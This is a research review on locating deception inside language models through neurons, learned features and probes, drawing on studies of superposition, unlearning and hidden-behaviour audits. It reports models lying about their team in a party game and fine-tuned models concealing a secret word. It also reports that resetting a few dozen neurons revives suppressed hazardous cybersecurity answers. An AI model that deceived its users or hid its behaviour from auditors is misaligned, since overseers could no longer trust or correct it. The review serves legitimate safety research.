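### Superposition and the return to neurons

The choice of unit to study matters because researchers disagree about whether single neurons have interpretable meanings. In a small model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a combination of neurons and reuses neurons for unrelated concepts.

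A made-up network with two neurons and three concepts shows how this could work:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cooking | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Chess | 0.26 | −0.97 |

No neuron stands for deception, and each responds most strongly to another concept. But a probe can still detect deception using the direction (0.71, 0.71), which gives 1 for deception and −0.5 for each of the other concepts. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. When the text is about both deception and cooking, the probe's output falls to 0.5.

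Several results from 2026 suggest that real models mostly don't work like this. If they did, a search for a deception neuron would find only neurons with mixed meanings. In one of these studies, Arora and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do.

Two publications from the interpretability company Goodfire go further. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, considers each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that a neuron's extra meanings usually develop from a core one, as when a neuron for "diy" also comes to respond to "do it yourself". The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what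 one considers a single job.

Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small feed-forward blocks. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in those blocks at every token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. An adequate description of a deception neuron would have to predict its activations on lies and on honest answers about the same topic.

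In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need at each token if their error may rise by 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A sparse model can therefore still need many neurons. inneratom-ai also calculated that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, if the count includes a block that processes every token and that Goodfire left untouched.

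Another commenter, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to the leading labs' models, whose architectures aren't public.

### Readable neurons and scattered facts

Anthropic's fellows programme produced two further studies. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 2760 in layer 28 responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

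An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. A deception search that scores only activations could likewise miss what a neuron does, so the output vector is worth checking too.

But a concept can involve many neurons even if each of them is readable. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on both studies, removing 15 of 18 test facts took between 44 and 273 neurons per fact. When the researchers disabled the neurons for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. If storing who wrote a novel takes dozens of neurons, deception probably takes more than a few, since it involves the truth, a listener and a goal.

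A behaviour that later training adds may be more concentrated. The second study examined 23 models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. In 14 of them, the correct answer was still the most probable on most questions that the model could answer before this training. 凤凰网 reports that in several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the suppressed answers the most probable again. For two of the forgetting methods, removing a single direction raised the share of correct answers that were most probable from 32–47% to 72–84%.

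Nothing suggests that these models give wrong answers to mislead anyone, so they aren't lying. But like liars, they represent an answer they don't give, and in some of them a few dozen neurons keep them from giving it. When researchers train a model to deceive and then find a handful of neurons behind the deception, the number may therefore be small because of how they trained the model. Deception that a model picked up in ordinary training could be spread across far more neurons.

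### Neurons compared with trained tools

In the second study, Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons as detectors and as steering vectors. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, using descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words they promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods.

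The detection result is about harmful text and doesn't carry over to dishonesty, because a lie can look harmless. For example, "The gearbox is fine" is a lie only because it contradicts the inspection report.

An auditing test in the same study is closer to deception. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, investigated 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, three times each. Some had learned to give hints about a secret word but never admit to it. The auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of audits when it could only read outputs, 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it had neuron readings as well.

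Neurons can help uncover what a model conceals, but they may do so because they encode the secret word, such as "moon", rather than the act of keeping it secret. The researchers also knew what each model was hiding and could compare the model with its original version. Neither is possible when a model has learned to deceive in ordinary training.

### Features with "deception" in their label

Learned features were supposed to solve the problem of mixed meanings. Autoencoders have tens of thousands of features, and a language model usually labels each one after reading the text that activates it. A researcher can then search the labels for "deception".

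In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features respond to lies. They adapted a party game with two teams, one of which has a secret leader. The model receives a transcript of six rounds and learns that it is the leader. The other players then demand to know which team it is on, and it is likely to lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models lied at least once, although each was tested only 2 to 30 times.

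In Google's published autoencoders for its Gemma models, features with labels like "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The researchers then steered more than a hundred deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. Even at the lowest setting, none of them stopped the model from lying about which team it was on. Steering a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

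A feature's label may describe only the topic of deception, not the act. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues learned features, lists one in Llama 3.1 8B as "Dishonesty and misrepresentation". According to a second automatic description, it detects words such as "lie" and "dishonest". A model that falsely claims to be on the other team doesn't use such words, so there is no reason to expect a feature like this to activate.

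The steering result isn't conclusive, because other features may have kept the model lying. Features with similar labels in the same model did affect its truthfulness score in the study of subjective-experience reports.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and looked for the features whose average activation differed most between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. But making an illegal trade isn't the same as deceiving someone. Among the most informative features were ones for securities regulation, financial transactions and quantities in structured data, which suggests the features tracked trading. The researchers also don't report testing the selected features on held-out prompts.

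*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, which compared honest, neutral and dishonest prompts, also chose features by how much their average activation changed. It used autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and about 128,000 in Llama 3.1 8B. Honest and neutral prompts produced similar feature activations, but the dishonest prompt changed them substantially, most sharply around layers 10 to 15 of Llama's 32. The paper describes the features that flip as a compact "honesty subspace".

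The similarity between honest and neutral prompts is a useful control because it shows that not every change of instruction has a large effect. But only one prompt contains the words "dishonest" and "deceptive", and the averages include every response, whether or not the model obeyed. On one set of factual claims, Gemma was right 81% of the time normally and 44% of the time under the dishonest prompt. Reversing every answer would have brought this down to 19%, so many of the "deceptive" activations preceded true answers. The features might track the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. Selecting the features that changed most also partly explains why only a few were found.

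The paper also found that simple statements about cities formed separate true and false clusters in a plot of the two main directions of variation, while more varied claims did not. The shift in learned features appeared for both kinds of statement, which is an advantage over crude summaries of the stream like this plot. However, a trained probe can also find a direction that such a plot misses.

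### What each unit is good for

For detecting lies, a direction from a trained probe is the best starting point if the researcher has labelled examples, because it can add up weak signals from hundreds of neurons. A probe is suitable for monitoring because it doesn't need to show where deception is located. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from breaking models down into components to near-term safety work, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that models don't mention in their reasoning.

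Features learned by sparse autoencoders are useful for generating ideas when there are no labelled lies, but a missing deception feature may only mean that the autoencoder didn't learn one. These features' advantage over neurons is also disputed. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises Cammarata's essay as saying that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

Neurons are better suited to tracing how a model produces a lie. A researcher can switch one off without training a second model. Attention heads help show how information from the instruction or the inspection report reaches the token where the model lies. A sensible search could therefore start with a probe that detects lies in new situations, calculate which neurons and heads contribute most to its score, and ablate them in groups of increasing size. If lying falls sharply after the first ten neurons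 are ablated and other groups of ten have little effect, it is plausible that deception sits in a few neurons. If lying falls a little with each additional hundred, deception is not confined to a short list of neurons.
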